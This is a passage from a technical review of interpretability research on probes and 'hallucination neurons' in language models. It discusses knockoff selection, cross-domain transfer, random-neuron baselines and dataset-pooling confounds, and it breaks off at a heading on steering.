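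The researcher then runs the lasso on the originals and knockoffs together, starting with a penalty so strong that every weight is zero and gradually reducing it. Relevant features tend to enter the model at a high penalty. Let Zⱼ be the penalty at which original feature j enters and Z̃ⱼ the penalty at which its knockoff enters. The score Wⱼ is the larger of the two, with a positive sign if the original entered first and a negative sign if the knockoff did.

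An irrelevant feature is equally likely to enter before or after its knockoff, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive scores are due to chance. For a target rate q, the method selects every feature with a score of at least

$$T = \min\left\{t > 0 : \frac{\#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q\right\}$$

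Suppose that 20 features score 1.5 or more and one scores −1.5 or less. The estimated false discovery rate at that threshold is 1/20, or 5%. This version controls a quantity close to the false discovery rate. A stricter version, which controls the rate exactly, adds one to the count of negative scores, raising the estimate to 2/20, or 10%. With a target of 10%, the stricter version must select at least ten features or none, because the numerator is always at least one. This would restrict hallucination probes, some of which select fewer than ten neurons.

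It is hard to construct a useful knockoff for a neuron that has a near-copy. If two neurons have a correlation of 0.99 and the researcher uses the same value of s for both, s can be at most 0.02, so each neuron has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its knockoff. Even if a neuron carries a strong signal, its knockoff may enter the lasso almost as early, or earlier, and the method will often fail to select the neuron. With exact copies, the construction fails because the data cannot determine how to divide the weight between them.

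Knockoffs lose power here because they test a feature's true weight, which measures what the feature adds once all the other features are known. If two neurons carry the same information, neither adds much to the other, so the method has little evidence for selecting either. Selection would therefore be good support for claiming that a neuron is unique, but a neuron that wasn't selected could still be an excellent detector.

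The original method also needs more examples than features. Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 neurons, so using them all would require more than that many labelled answers, and Gao and colleagues trained on only 2,000 questions. The method's guarantee also assumes a continuous outcome with normally distributed noise, but a hallucination label is either 0 or 1. Later research, including *Controlling the false discovery rate in high-dimensional linear models using model-X knockoffs* (2025), uses a version for high-dimensional data. Another option would be to cluster the neurons using one set of questions, average each cluster to get a few hundred features, and look for discoveries among those features on a separate, larger set.

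## Do the selected neurons transfer to other domains?

A hallucination detector is most useful if it works on questions unlike those in its training data. Gao and colleagues selected neurons on trivia and tested them on other short factual questions, and Cavus and colleagues found some transfer among three question-answering datasets. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested probes on tasks that differ much more. The probes worked fairly well within a domain but only slightly better than chance in others. They conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature and that each domain has its own hallucination neurons. Their data clearly show that the probes fail to transfer, but the tasks differ in format as well as subject, so the failure may have other explanations.

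### Six tasks and five models

The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3.5-mini, Nemotron-Mini-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all tuned to follow instructions. Each answered 1,000 questions from one benchmark per domain:

| Domain | Benchmark | Task | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | TriviaQA | Answer a factual question | Free text |
| Legal | CaseHOLD | Identify what a court decided | One of five options |
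| Financial | FinancialPhraseBank | Classify the sentiment of a sentence | One of three labels |
| Science | ARC-Challenge | Answer a school science question | One of four options |
| Moral | ETHICS | Judge whether an action is acceptable | One of two labels |
| Code | Devign | Decide whether code has a vulnerability | One of two labels |

An answer counted as a hallucination if it did not match the benchmark's reference. This definition covers much more than made-up facts, including errors such as labeling a neutral sentence "positive".

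Vaddi and Vaddi kept the name CETT for their measure of a neuron's contribution but changed the formula to

$$\text{CETT}_j = a_j\,\lVert w_j\rVert_2$$

where a_j is the neuron's activation and w_j is its column in the down-projection. Gao and colleagues divided the size of this contribution by the size of the block's whole output. Without that denominator, a neuron with an activation of −0.98 and a column of length 0.5 scores −0.49, compared with 0.035 in the earlier example. The new version keeps the sign of the activation, which the original lost. But its values also depend on the overall scale of activity in each layer, which could vary with a prompt's length and format and make transfer harder.

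The paper reports about 917,000 features for Llama-3.1-8B. But its figures of 32 layers and 14,336 neurons per layer give 458,752, almost exactly half, so the reported number is probably a mistake.

For each model and domain, the researchers trained an L1 probe, choosing the penalty that gave the best cross-validated AUROC in that domain. They then tested every probe on all six domains. This produced 30 within-domain results and 150 cross-domain results.

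### The transfer matrix

The table gives the AUROCs averaged over the five models. Rows are training domains and columns are test domains.

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
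| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The mean AUROC was 0.783 within domains and 0.563 across them, a gap of 0.220. The gap ranged from 0.160 for Llama to 0.294 for Phi and showed no consistent trend with model size.

The probes' average score fell from 0.783 to 0.563, which Vaddi and Vaddi describe as a loss of about 28% of their discriminative power. That figure understates the loss, because a probe no better than chance scores 0.5. The probes' lead over chance fell from 0.283 to 0.063, a loss of 78%. Setting a new cut-off for each domain would not recover the loss.

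Code probes averaged 0.507 on other domains, and probes from other domains averaged 0.515 on code. The researchers suggest that detecting vulnerabilities uses "maximally distinct neural pathways". But the code probes reached only 0.585 on code itself, so they had little signal to transfer. Leaving code out raises the mean within domains to 0.823 and the mean across domains to 0.590, so code does not account for the gap between the two means.

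Law and science were the main exception. Probes trained on law scored 0.698 on science, and probes trained on science scored 0.722 on law. In Mistral the figures were 0.873 and 0.845, close to its results within each domain. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both subjects use structured logical reasoning. Law and science are also the only two domains in which the model chooses from a list of answers specific to each question. If a model tends to pick the first option when it is unsure, a probe that detects this choice could work in both domains without detecting anything about reasoning.

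Individual results are much less reliable than the averages. The largest test set had 264 examples, and the smallest, for Llama on moral judgement, had 26. With 26 examples, even if half were errors, a useless probe would score between about 0.27 and 0.73 in 95% of samples. On this smallest set, Llama's trivia probe scored 0.876, while the probe trained on moral judgement scored 0.805.

The paper's robustness analysis also gives different AUROCs for what should be the same probes. Llama's financial probe scores 0.890 in the main results but 0.662 in the robustness analysis, with a 95% interval of 0.529 to 0.777. In 6 of the 30 cases, the main result lies outside the robustness analysis's interval. The mean within-domain AUROC hardly changes, from 0.783 in the main results to 0.793 in the robustness analysis.

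### Probes that rank answers the wrong way round

The AUROC was below 0.5 in 42 of the 150 transfers, meaning the probe tended to score correct answers above errors. The lowest was 0.210, for Nemotron's code probe on moral judgement. Phi's legal and science probes had AUROCs of 0.256 and 0.332 on moral judgement. Phi's moral test set had 192 examples, so chance is unlikely to explain such low values.

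Studies treat such reversals differently. Orgad and colleagues measured transfer by the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so they would record 0.210 as 0.790. By that measure, the average transfer here would rise from 0.563 to about 0.60. This can help find information shared between domains, but anyone using the detector would need labelled examples from the new domain to know whether to reverse its scores.

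Vaddi and Vaddi take the lowest scores as evidence of opposed mechanisms of hallucination in different domains. In these cases, neurons that predict errors in one domain do predict correct answers in another, but it does not follow that the neurons take part in such mechanisms.

A probe may instead have learned which label the model chose. This is an inference from the design of the tasks, not a finding of the study. Suppose half of 100 scenarios describe wrong actions, and a model labels all 50 of those correctly but also calls 20 of the acceptable actions wrong. All 20 errors are then labeled "wrong", while the 80 correct answers include 50 labeled "wrong" and 30 labeled "acceptable". Pairing each error with each correct answer gives 1,600 pairs. A probe that detects only the label "wrong" would rank 600 of them correctly and tie on the other 1,000, for an AUROC of 0.69. If it detected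 "acceptable" instead, it would score 0.31.

When the true labels are evenly split, a probe of this kind can approach 0.75 in one direction and 0.25 in the other. The two lowest transfers, 0.210 and 0.256, are close to the lower limit. But moral probes averaged 0.846 within their own domain, which is above the upper limit of 0.75. If the scenarios were evenly split, those probes must have used something besides the chosen label, so this explanation is incomplete.

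The differences between models also fit the explanation. Transfer from law to moral judgement averaged 0.552, but it was 0.779 for Nemotron, 0.747 for Qwen, 0.374 for Mistral and 0.256 for Phi. Models could easily differ in which label they overuse. If law and morality required opposed mechanisms, the direction of transfer should be more consistent across models.

A probe's results can reverse for reasons other than opposed mechanisms. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained dense probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements but had an AUROC close to zero on negated ones. This would happen if the probes detected whether the city and country belonged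 together and ignored the word "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both types of statement.

### Controlling for the chosen answer

As a simple control, researchers could test each probe separately on answers with the same label, such as only the scenarios the model labeled "wrong". A probe that detected nothing except the label would then score 0.5. If Phi's legal probe still scored about 0.256 within each group, the label could not explain the score. Researchers could also train a probe on the chosen label alone and test it across domains in the same way.

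Li and colleagues used a stricter control on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions. Their baseline included the question, the letter and text of the answer the model selected, and the model's scores for the possible answers. Adding hidden states to this baseline raised AUROC by only 0.029 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The second task asked models to recall catalogue identifiers for security weaknesses and attack techniques, and an answer counted as an error if it included a nonexistent identifier. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifiers in each answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.983. A probe could therefore score highly on this task just by recovering what the model had written.

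The same problem can occur in free text. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models wrote conclusions and two other language models judged them. For a 4-billion-parameter model under strict grading, ten visible features of the answer, including length, format and completeness, reached an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on hidden states. The visible features did well because the models often failed by writing fragments or incomplete conclusions.

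This may be relevant to a second set of results from Vaddi and Vaddi, who repeated their experiment with prompts that told the models to think step by step. The mean AUROC within domains rose slightly, from 0.783 to 0.806, but Mistral's score on trivia rose from 0.824 to 0.995, possibly because some longer replies never reached an answer, which a probe could easily detect. In 6 of the 30 cases, the two prompts gave identical results. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute this to identical answers, but a different prompt should change the activations even when the answer is the same, so the software may have reused stored results.

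### How stable were the selections?

Vaddi and Vaddi refitted every probe with five random seeds and compared the selected neurons. Across 60 experiments, counting both kinds of prompt, the mean Jaccard similarity was 0.467, with a range of 0.351 to 0.640. If two fits each select 100 neurons, a similarity of 0.467 means they share about 64.

The researchers say this confirms that the neurons reflect "genuine signal rather than artifacts of a particular random initialization". Agreement between seeds does show that the choice is far from random, but it cannot establish that the signal is genuine, because a neuron that correlates with the labels by chance in one set of 1,000 questions could be selected in every refit on those questions. AUROC on new questions is better evidence, and most of the probes do well on it within their own domain.

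The paper does not specify what the seed changed. If it changed only the order in which the algorithm updated the weights, the low similarity is a bad sign, because the training problem is convex, so a fully converged fit should normally return the same neurons each time. If the seed also changed which questions were used for training, some variation is normal, although the training sets would still have overlapped heavily. In either case, about a third of the neurons in one list would be missing from the next.

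The study measured how well probes transferred between domains but did not report how much the selected neurons overlapped, so it did not directly test the claim that each domain has its own population of neurons. Two probes could share many neurons and still transfer badly because they weight those neurons differently. Researchers measuring the overlap would have to compare it with 0.467, because even two fits within one domain do not select exactly the same neurons.

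### What happened when the neurons were scaled

As noted earlier, removing the selected neurons hardly changed the hallucination rate. The full experiment scaled each domain's top-ranked H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in Qwen, Mistral and Llama, and also measured the effect on other domains:

| Intervention | Change in hallucination rate within the domain | Change in other domains |
|---|---|---|
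| H-Neurons removed (α = 0) | +0.0019 (p = 0.316) | +0.0001 |
| H-Neurons tripled (α = 3) | −0.0006 | −0.0042 (p = 0.535) |
| Random neurons, all factors | About 0.000 | About 0.000 |

Three models, six domains and 200 questions per domain make 3,600 answers, so an increase of 0.0019 is about seven more errors. If the neurons caused hallucinations, one would expect removing them to reduce errors. If the significance test compared the 18 combinations of model and domain, its p-value implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 0.6. The experiment was therefore precise enough to rule out a large average effect from removing these particular neurons.

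The experiment could still have missed smaller changes. The models always gave their most probable answer, so an intervention that lowered the probability of a wrong label from 90% to 60% would not have changed the error rate. Measuring the probability of the correct answer would be more sensitive. Opposing effects might also have cancelled out. Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights, whereas Vaddi and Vaddi define H-Neurons as all those with non-zero weights. If they scaled neurons with negative weights too, they suppressed neurons associated with correct answers along with those associated with errors.

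Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons are markers of hallucination but not sufficient to control it, which fits the data. They also warn that suppressing neurons selected in the wrong domain could increase hallucinations, because some transfers are below chance. Their experiment does not support this warning, since removing neurons selected in one domain changed the error rate in other domains by only 0.0001.

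### Different domains or different tasks?

Other studies also report that detectors often fail on new kinds of data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that none of the methods it tested beat random guessing outside the training distribution. In *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026), Deng, Fang and colleagues treat poor transfer as a general weakness of current detectors and propose a method based on simulated conversations to address it.

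The closest comparison is *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025), which trained probes on hidden states from seven datasets. Probes transferred among three datasets of general factual questions, but not to or from biology and mathematics. Sparse probes for two of the factual datasets, TriviaQA and NQ, shared more than 30% of their selected dimensions, while most pairs of datasets shared less than 15%. L1 selection can vary even within one task, so low overlap alone is weak evidence. But dense probes showed a similar pattern. Their directions for TriviaQA and NQ had a cosine similarity above 0.7, while most other pairs were below 0.5.

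Two domains can share a signal even when probes transfer poorly between them. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained dense probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The probes transferred well among these five kinds but did poorly on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user, and on a test where the user expects false statements, so a true one counts as a lie. A probe trained on that second test scored only about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. But a single probe trained on all the domains together performed well on each.

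The ethical statements in that study came from ETHICS, the benchmark that Vaddi and Vaddi used for moral judgement. Transfer succeeded when the labels were for whether a statement described ethical behaviour, and mostly failed when they were for whether the model's own judgement was correct. The subject of morality alone is therefore unlikely to explain the failures, although the studies also differ in model size and type of probe.

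Vaddi and Vaddi did not train a probe on several domains at once. Azizian and colleagues did, and their probe trained on all seven tasks performed almost as well as the separate probes, but one trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh. These results agree with those of Ying and colleagues, whose joint probe was trained on examples from every domain. One detector may therefore work for several known domains if its training data cover them all, but there is little reason to expect it to work on an unfamiliar task.

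To separate the effect of subject from that of format, researchers could ask free-text factual questions about law, finance and science, label all the answers by the same rule, and test each probe on the subjects it wasn't trained on. They could also rewrite the trivia questions as multiple choice and test whether a probe trained on one format works on the other. If probes transferred across subjects but not across formats, the six-domain results would mostly reflect differences between tasks rather than a separate hallucination mechanism for each field.

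## Random neurons as a baseline: the 2026 medical study

If a small set of neurons carries most of a model's information about hallucination, a probe on those neurons should do much better than a probe on randomly chosen ones. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical questions in *Readable but Not Controllable*. Selected neurons had a clear advantage only in very small sets, and a few hundred random neurons from the same layer did almost as well as selected ones. The researchers conclude that the signal is redundant and spread across many neurons. But their main scores pool four datasets with very different error rates, so a probe can do well just by recognising which dataset a question comes from.

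### Models, questions and error rates

The study used four open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. BioMistral, Meditron and PMC-LLaMA are medical models built on earlier Mistral and Llama models, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a general-purpose model.

Two of the datasets, MedQA and MedMCQA, contain multiple-choice exam questions. The other two are parts of PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about medical research papers. Human annotators answered the questions in one part, and a program generated the questions and answers in the other. All these questions have fixed options, so a hallucination here is in effect a wrong choice. The table gives the share of answers that counted as hallucinations:

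| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA, annotated | PubMedQA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 57.4% | 61.4% | 29.1% | 4.5% |
| Meditron | 74.2% | 71.1% | 34.9% | 4.7% |
| PMC-LLaMA | 74.6% | 71.3% | 43.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 29.4% | 22.4% | 20.7% | 1.8% |

Some of these rates are close to those of random guessing. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020), which introduced MedQA, gives each US licensing question four options, so guessing is wrong 75% of the time. Guessing has the same error rate on nearly all MedMCQA questions, since 99.6% of the training questions processed for *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) have four options. Meditron and PMC-LLaMA do barely better than guessing on MedQA.

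According to *PubMedQA* (2019), the correct answer is "yes" for 92.8% of questions in the generated part of the dataset and 55.2% in the annotated part. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore be wrong on 7.2% of the generated questions and 44.8% of the annotated ones. PMC-LLaMA's error rates are 7.2% and 43.7%.

The researchers recorded the neurons of one layer at two positions, the prompt and the first token of the reply, using both raw activations and a version of CETT. They ranked the neurons by each one's own AUROC and trained probes on the top ones. At the first token of the reply, the best probes on raw activations used layer 17 of BioMistral, 14 of Meditron, 10 of PMC-LLaMA and 15 of Llama. These scored higher than the best probes at the prompt in every model except PMC-LLaMA, where the two positions were almost equal (0.767 and 0.768).

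A model may already have written its choice by the first generated token, and a probe could learn to recognise that choice. This can explain only a small part of the scores, because probes at the prompt position scored at most 0.020 lower.

### How the lead over random neurons shrinks

For each number of neurons k, Vankadaru and colleagues compared a probe on the top k neurons with a probe on k random neurons from the same layer. The probe on selected neurons performed better when k was below about 50, but the two performed similarly by the time k reached about 300. The next table compares the best probe on selected neurons with a probe on 500 random neurons, and also includes an L1 probe.

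| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | L1 probe | Neurons kept by the L1 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.804 | 3,806 of 14,336 |
| Meditron | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.800 | 1,619 of 11,008 |
| PMC-LLaMA | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.766 | 1,767 of 11,008 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.863 | 0.858 | 0.854 | 3,046 of 14,336 |

Selection adds 0.002 to 0.007 with raw activations and 0.008 to 0.013 with CETT. The L1 probes keep 15% to 27% of the layer, which is hardly sparse, although that share depends on the penalty's strength.

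A simple model shows why the lead shrinks. Suppose that every neuron in a layer is a noisy copy of one hidden quantity, which by itself would separate wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.81. Suppose also that all the noise is normally distributed and independent, and that the probe averages k neurons. If a is each neuron's correlation with the hidden quantity within each class of answers, the probe's AUROC is

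$$\text{AUROC}(k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.878}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1-a^2}{a^2 k}}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ(0.878) is 0.81. If the selected neurons have a correlation of 0.7 with the hidden quantity and random neurons have one of 0.25, this gives:

| Neurons (k) | Selected | Random | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
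| 300 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Averaging removes the noise, so both probes approach 0.81. The probe on selected neurons gets there with fewer neurons, but adding more doesn't improve it further because they all carry the same information. Ranking neurons one at a time increases this redundancy, since the top-ranked neurons can be near-copies of each other.

A reported lead over random neurons therefore means little unless the number of neurons is also reported. Gao and colleagues found their lead in Gemma 3 4B with about 35 neurons, few enough that selection still helps. With several hundred, the lead might have been much smaller.

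A probe on every neuron in BioMistral's layer scored only 0.769, below the 0.807 for 500 random neurons. More neurons cannot contain less information, so the lower score is probably due to overfitting. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) describes this effect in dense probes that detect unsupported statements. With the default penalty, a probe on the full hidden state had an AUROC of up to 0.9995 on its training data but only 0.786 to 0.851 on test data. Tuning the penalty raised the test scores to between 0.886 and 0.900. BioMistral's L1 probe, which uses a different penalty, also recovers most of the loss. The full-layer score is therefore not an upper limit on the information in the layer.

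### The same comparison within single datasets

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, ran a similar comparison on general knowledge questions. They used factual statements from CounterFact to select neurons from all layers of Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. They then trained probes on those neurons for TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and tested each dataset separately. For every set size from 4 to 256, they compared the selected neurons with 250 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer.

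On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the average random set at every set size in every model, and their lead was largest in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they beat it only in sets of up to 64 neurons for Mistral and up to 128 for Llama, and at no size for Qwen.

With several thousand neurons, the selected sets did slightly worse than random ones. On CounterFact itself, the selected neurons scored 0.825 for Mistral, 0.738 for Qwen and 0.753 for Llama, while random neurons from the whole model averaged 0.829, 0.753 and 0.768. The random neurons were not matched to the selected ones by layer, so part of the difference may come from their better spread over layers.

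The pattern over k therefore also appears without a mixture of datasets. But the trivia results do not fully support the medical study's claim that a few hundred random neurons are enough, because at 256 neurons the selected ones still did slightly better than random ones.

### What the error rates alone would score

A probe can score well on pooled data without detecting anything about individual answers. A detector that gave each answer its dataset's error rate as a score would rank every MedQA answer above every PubMedQA answer. Because MedQA has far more errors, this would put many wrong answers above correct ones.

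The following arithmetic is not from the medical study, but it uses only the counts in its appendix. For Meditron, these are:

| Dataset | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 7,548 | 2,629 | 74.2% |
| MedMCQA | 3,549 | 1,446 | 71.1% |
| PubMedQA, annotated | 325 | 605 | 34.9% |
| PubMedQA, generated | 225 | 4,585 | 4.7% |
| Total | 11,647 | 9,265 | 55.7% |

There are 11,647 × 9,265, or about 107.9 million, pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. The detector ranks a pair correctly if the wrong answer comes from a dataset with a higher error rate:

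- 7,548 wrong MedQA answers score above 6,636 correct answers from the other datasets, which makes 50.1 million pairs.
- 3,549 wrong MedMCQA answers score above 5,190 correct PubMedQA answers, which makes 18.4 million.
- 325 wrong answers from the annotated part of PubMedQA score above 4,585 correct ones from the generated part, which makes 1.5 million.

That is 70.0 million pairs in total. In another 26.2 million, both answers come from the same dataset and tie, so each counts as half. The AUROC is

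$$\frac{70.0 + 26.2/2}{107.9} = 0.770$$

The same calculation for all four models gives:

| Model | Dataset error rate only | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.719 | 0.808 | 0.089 |
| Meditron | 0.770 | 0.796 | 0.026 |
| PMC-LLaMA | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.667 | 0.863 | 0.196 |

This comparison is fair only if the probe scores also come from pooled data, and they almost certainly do. For each model, the counts for the four datasets add up exactly to the total number of examples the study lists. In a separate comparison of token positions, PMC-LLaMA's probe at the first generated token scores 0.763 overall but no more than 0.746 on any one dataset. An average of the four datasets' scores could not exceed the highest of them, so the overall score must come from ranking the answers from all four datasets together.

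Pooling also affects precision, the study's other measure of usefulness. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. When Meditron's probe catches 90% of the errors, its precision is 73.9%. Flagging every exam answer and no PubMedQA answer would catch 95% of the errors with a precision of 73.1%. The researchers single out Meditron and PMC-LLaMA for their high precision, but it is high mainly because those two models make more errors.

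In a well-known precedent from medical imaging, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one system and 1.2% of those from the other. The network had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test set but only 0.805 and 0.733 on the separate ones. Ranking the combined test images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. The researchers also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. A tenfold difference between the sites improved the network's score on new images from those sites, but not on images from a third hospital system.

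The size of the problem depends on how much the groups differ. RAGTruth contains answers from six language models with hallucination rates of 9.3% to 55.8%. On this dataset, Rathmayr and colleagues' best detector scores 0.924 on pooled data and averages 0.896 when each model is scored separately. The problem is much larger in *HalluPrism* (2026), where the task is to predict which type of failure will occur in a model that reads images, and a prediction based only on the dataset's name reaches an AUROC of 0.976.

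Hussain and Kantarcioglu use a standard test, shuffling the test labels to check that a probe's average AUROC drops to about 0.5. But shuffling labels across a pool of datasets also removes the differences in their error rates, so a probe that detected only which dataset an example came from would also pass. Shuffling the labels within each dataset would expose such a probe.

### Scores within each dataset

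A simpler solution is to score every dataset separately. The medical study does this in its appendix, with probes trained and tested on the same dataset:

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA, annotated | PubMedQA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.661 | 0.722 | 0.868 | 0.954 |
| Meditron | 0.582 | 0.612 | 0.852 | 0.939 |
| PMC-LLaMA | 0.586 | 0.600 | 0.719 | 0.778 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.785 | 0.859 | 0.834 | 0.974 |

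On exam questions, the probes for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA are only a little better than chance. Both models were close to guessing on those questions, so most of their correct answers were probably lucky. Whether a guess is correct depends on the answer key, which the model's activations don't record. A probe could still score slightly above 0.5 by identifying the few questions the model can answer without guessing.

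The separate scores can also account for Meditron's 0.796. The calculation above counted pairs from the same dataset as one half. Replacing that half with each dataset's AUROC raises the total from 0.770 to 0.795. This is consistent with a detector that recognises the dataset and has a weak signal within the exam questions. It is not proof, because different probes produced the separate scores and the pooled probe could have reached the same total in another way.

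The high scores on PubMedQA also call for some caution. If a model nearly always answers "yes", its errors are the questions whose correct answer is "no". A probe might then predict the errors from the wording of the question or the abstract, without detecting anything about what the model knows. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe several such cues, including the topic, since some topics are harder than others, and the question format, since binary questions are easier to guess than open ones. They found that the accuracy of LLaMA-3-8B on one set of factual questions was close to 0 or 1 in many domains, so even within a single dataset a probe could succeed by recognising the topic.

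To measure the effect, Seo and colleagues propose subtracting the score that question-side information achieves alone from the full score. With dataset error rates as the question-side information, the difference is 0.026 for Meditron and 0.196 for Llama. This difference is only a rough guide because AUROCs are not additive, and the separate scores for each dataset are easier to interpret.

Llama's probes did much better on the exam questions. They also transferred between the two exam sets, with AUROCs of 0.762 and 0.821, whereas Meditron's scored 0.511 and 0.530. Llama answers most exam questions correctly, so the difference between its guesses and its answers based on learned information is larger and easier to detect.

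### Is the hallucination signal redundant?

Vankadaru and colleagues base their claim of redundancy mainly on the strong performance of random neurons. For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, that performance may have little to do with hallucination. A four-option exam question looks very different from a yes/no question about a research paper, and many neurons in a layer probably respond to the difference. A few hundred random neurons would then be enough to identify the dataset, which alone gives an AUROC of about 0.76 or 0.77. Their random neurons scored 0.789 and 0.763.

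The claim is more convincing for Llama. Its random neurons reached 0.858, while the error rates alone give 0.667, so those neurons must carry a good deal of information beyond which dataset a question came from. Some of that information could still be about the question's topic or difficulty.

The CounterFact results of Derogar Odolou and colleagues are better evidence. They paired each hallucinated example with a truthful one about the same type of relation, so a probe could not succeed just by learning that some relations are harder. Random neurons still did as well as selected ones. Redundancy is therefore a reasonable conclusion for factual questions. To establish it for medical questions, researchers would need to repeat the sweep over k within each dataset, preferably with models that are not guessing.

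Redundancy is also common in neural networks. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained probes on random neurons from the last hidden layer of image models. When sorting images into ten classes, a probe on 20% of the neurons in one such layer came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe on the full layer. Many random subsets worked about equally well. If random neurons can replace a full layer on many tasks, their success at detecting hallucination is not specific to how models represent errors.

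### Different neurons at different tokens

Vankadaru and colleagues also compared the neurons that they selected at different token positions. The lists had almost nothing in common:

| Measure | BioMistral | Meditron | PMC-LLaMA | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity, top 50 | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| Jaccard similarity, random sets | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| CKA, top 500 | 0.951 | 0.896 | 0.862 | 0.924 |

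Two lists of 50 neurons with a Jaccard similarity of 0.032 share about three neurons, and lists with a similarity of 0.004 share fewer than one on average. This overlap is larger than chance would produce but far too small to describe the neurons as a fixed set of hallucination neurons.

The change of position may not be the main cause. The study also compared neurons selected from raw activations with neurons selected from CETT, a different measure of a neuron's activity, in the same layer and at the same token. Each pair of 50-neuron lists shared only one to four neurons, although the two types of probe differed in AUROC by no more than about 0.005.

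To see whether the model's overall activity stays similar when the individual neurons change, the researchers used centred kernel alignment, or CKA. This measure compares two sets of neurons recorded on the same answers, and the sets may differ in size. For each set, one subtracts every neuron's mean and then builds a table of how similar the activations are for each pair of answers. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives the formula for comparing two such tables, K and L:

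$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

The usual linear version of HSIC (the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion) multiplies the matching entries of the two tables, adds up the products and scales the sum by a constant. CKA is high when answers that produce similar activations in one set of neurons also produce similar activations in the other. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) explains that CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and does not depend on the overall size of the activations. With one neuron in each set, linear CKA is the square of the correlation between the two neurons, so a correlation of 0.9 gives a CKA of 0.81.

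The CKA values of 0.86 to 0.95 show that the selected neurons at different positions group the answers in much the same way. Vankadaru and colleagues take this as evidence that the hallucination signal is a stable pattern that different neurons can express. However, CKA measures all the variation between answers, whether or not it is related to hallucination.

A single strong pattern can also dominate linear CKA. In Meditron, one weighted combination of neurons accounts for 74% of the variance. Suppose two sets of neurons share this pattern, and the remaining 26% of the variance in each set is spread evenly over ten patterns that the other set lacks. Linear CKA squares the variances, so it would still be 0.74² / (0.74² + 10 × 0.026²), or about 0.99.

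That dominant pattern may well be the difference between the datasets. Used alone as a detector, it scores 0.774 for Meditron and 0.763 for PMC-LLaMA, close to the 0.770 and 0.758 obtained from the error rates. If so, a high CKA would mostly show that the model distinguishes exam questions from PubMedQA questions at every position.

The CKA comparison also needs a baseline from random sets of neurons, which the study reports only for Jaccard similarity. In the image models that Nanda and colleagues tested, the CKA between two random sets of neurons became fairly high once the sets were large enough. If 500 random neurons at each position had a CKA of about 0.9, the result for the selected neurons would not distinguish them from random ones.

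### Steering with the selected neurons

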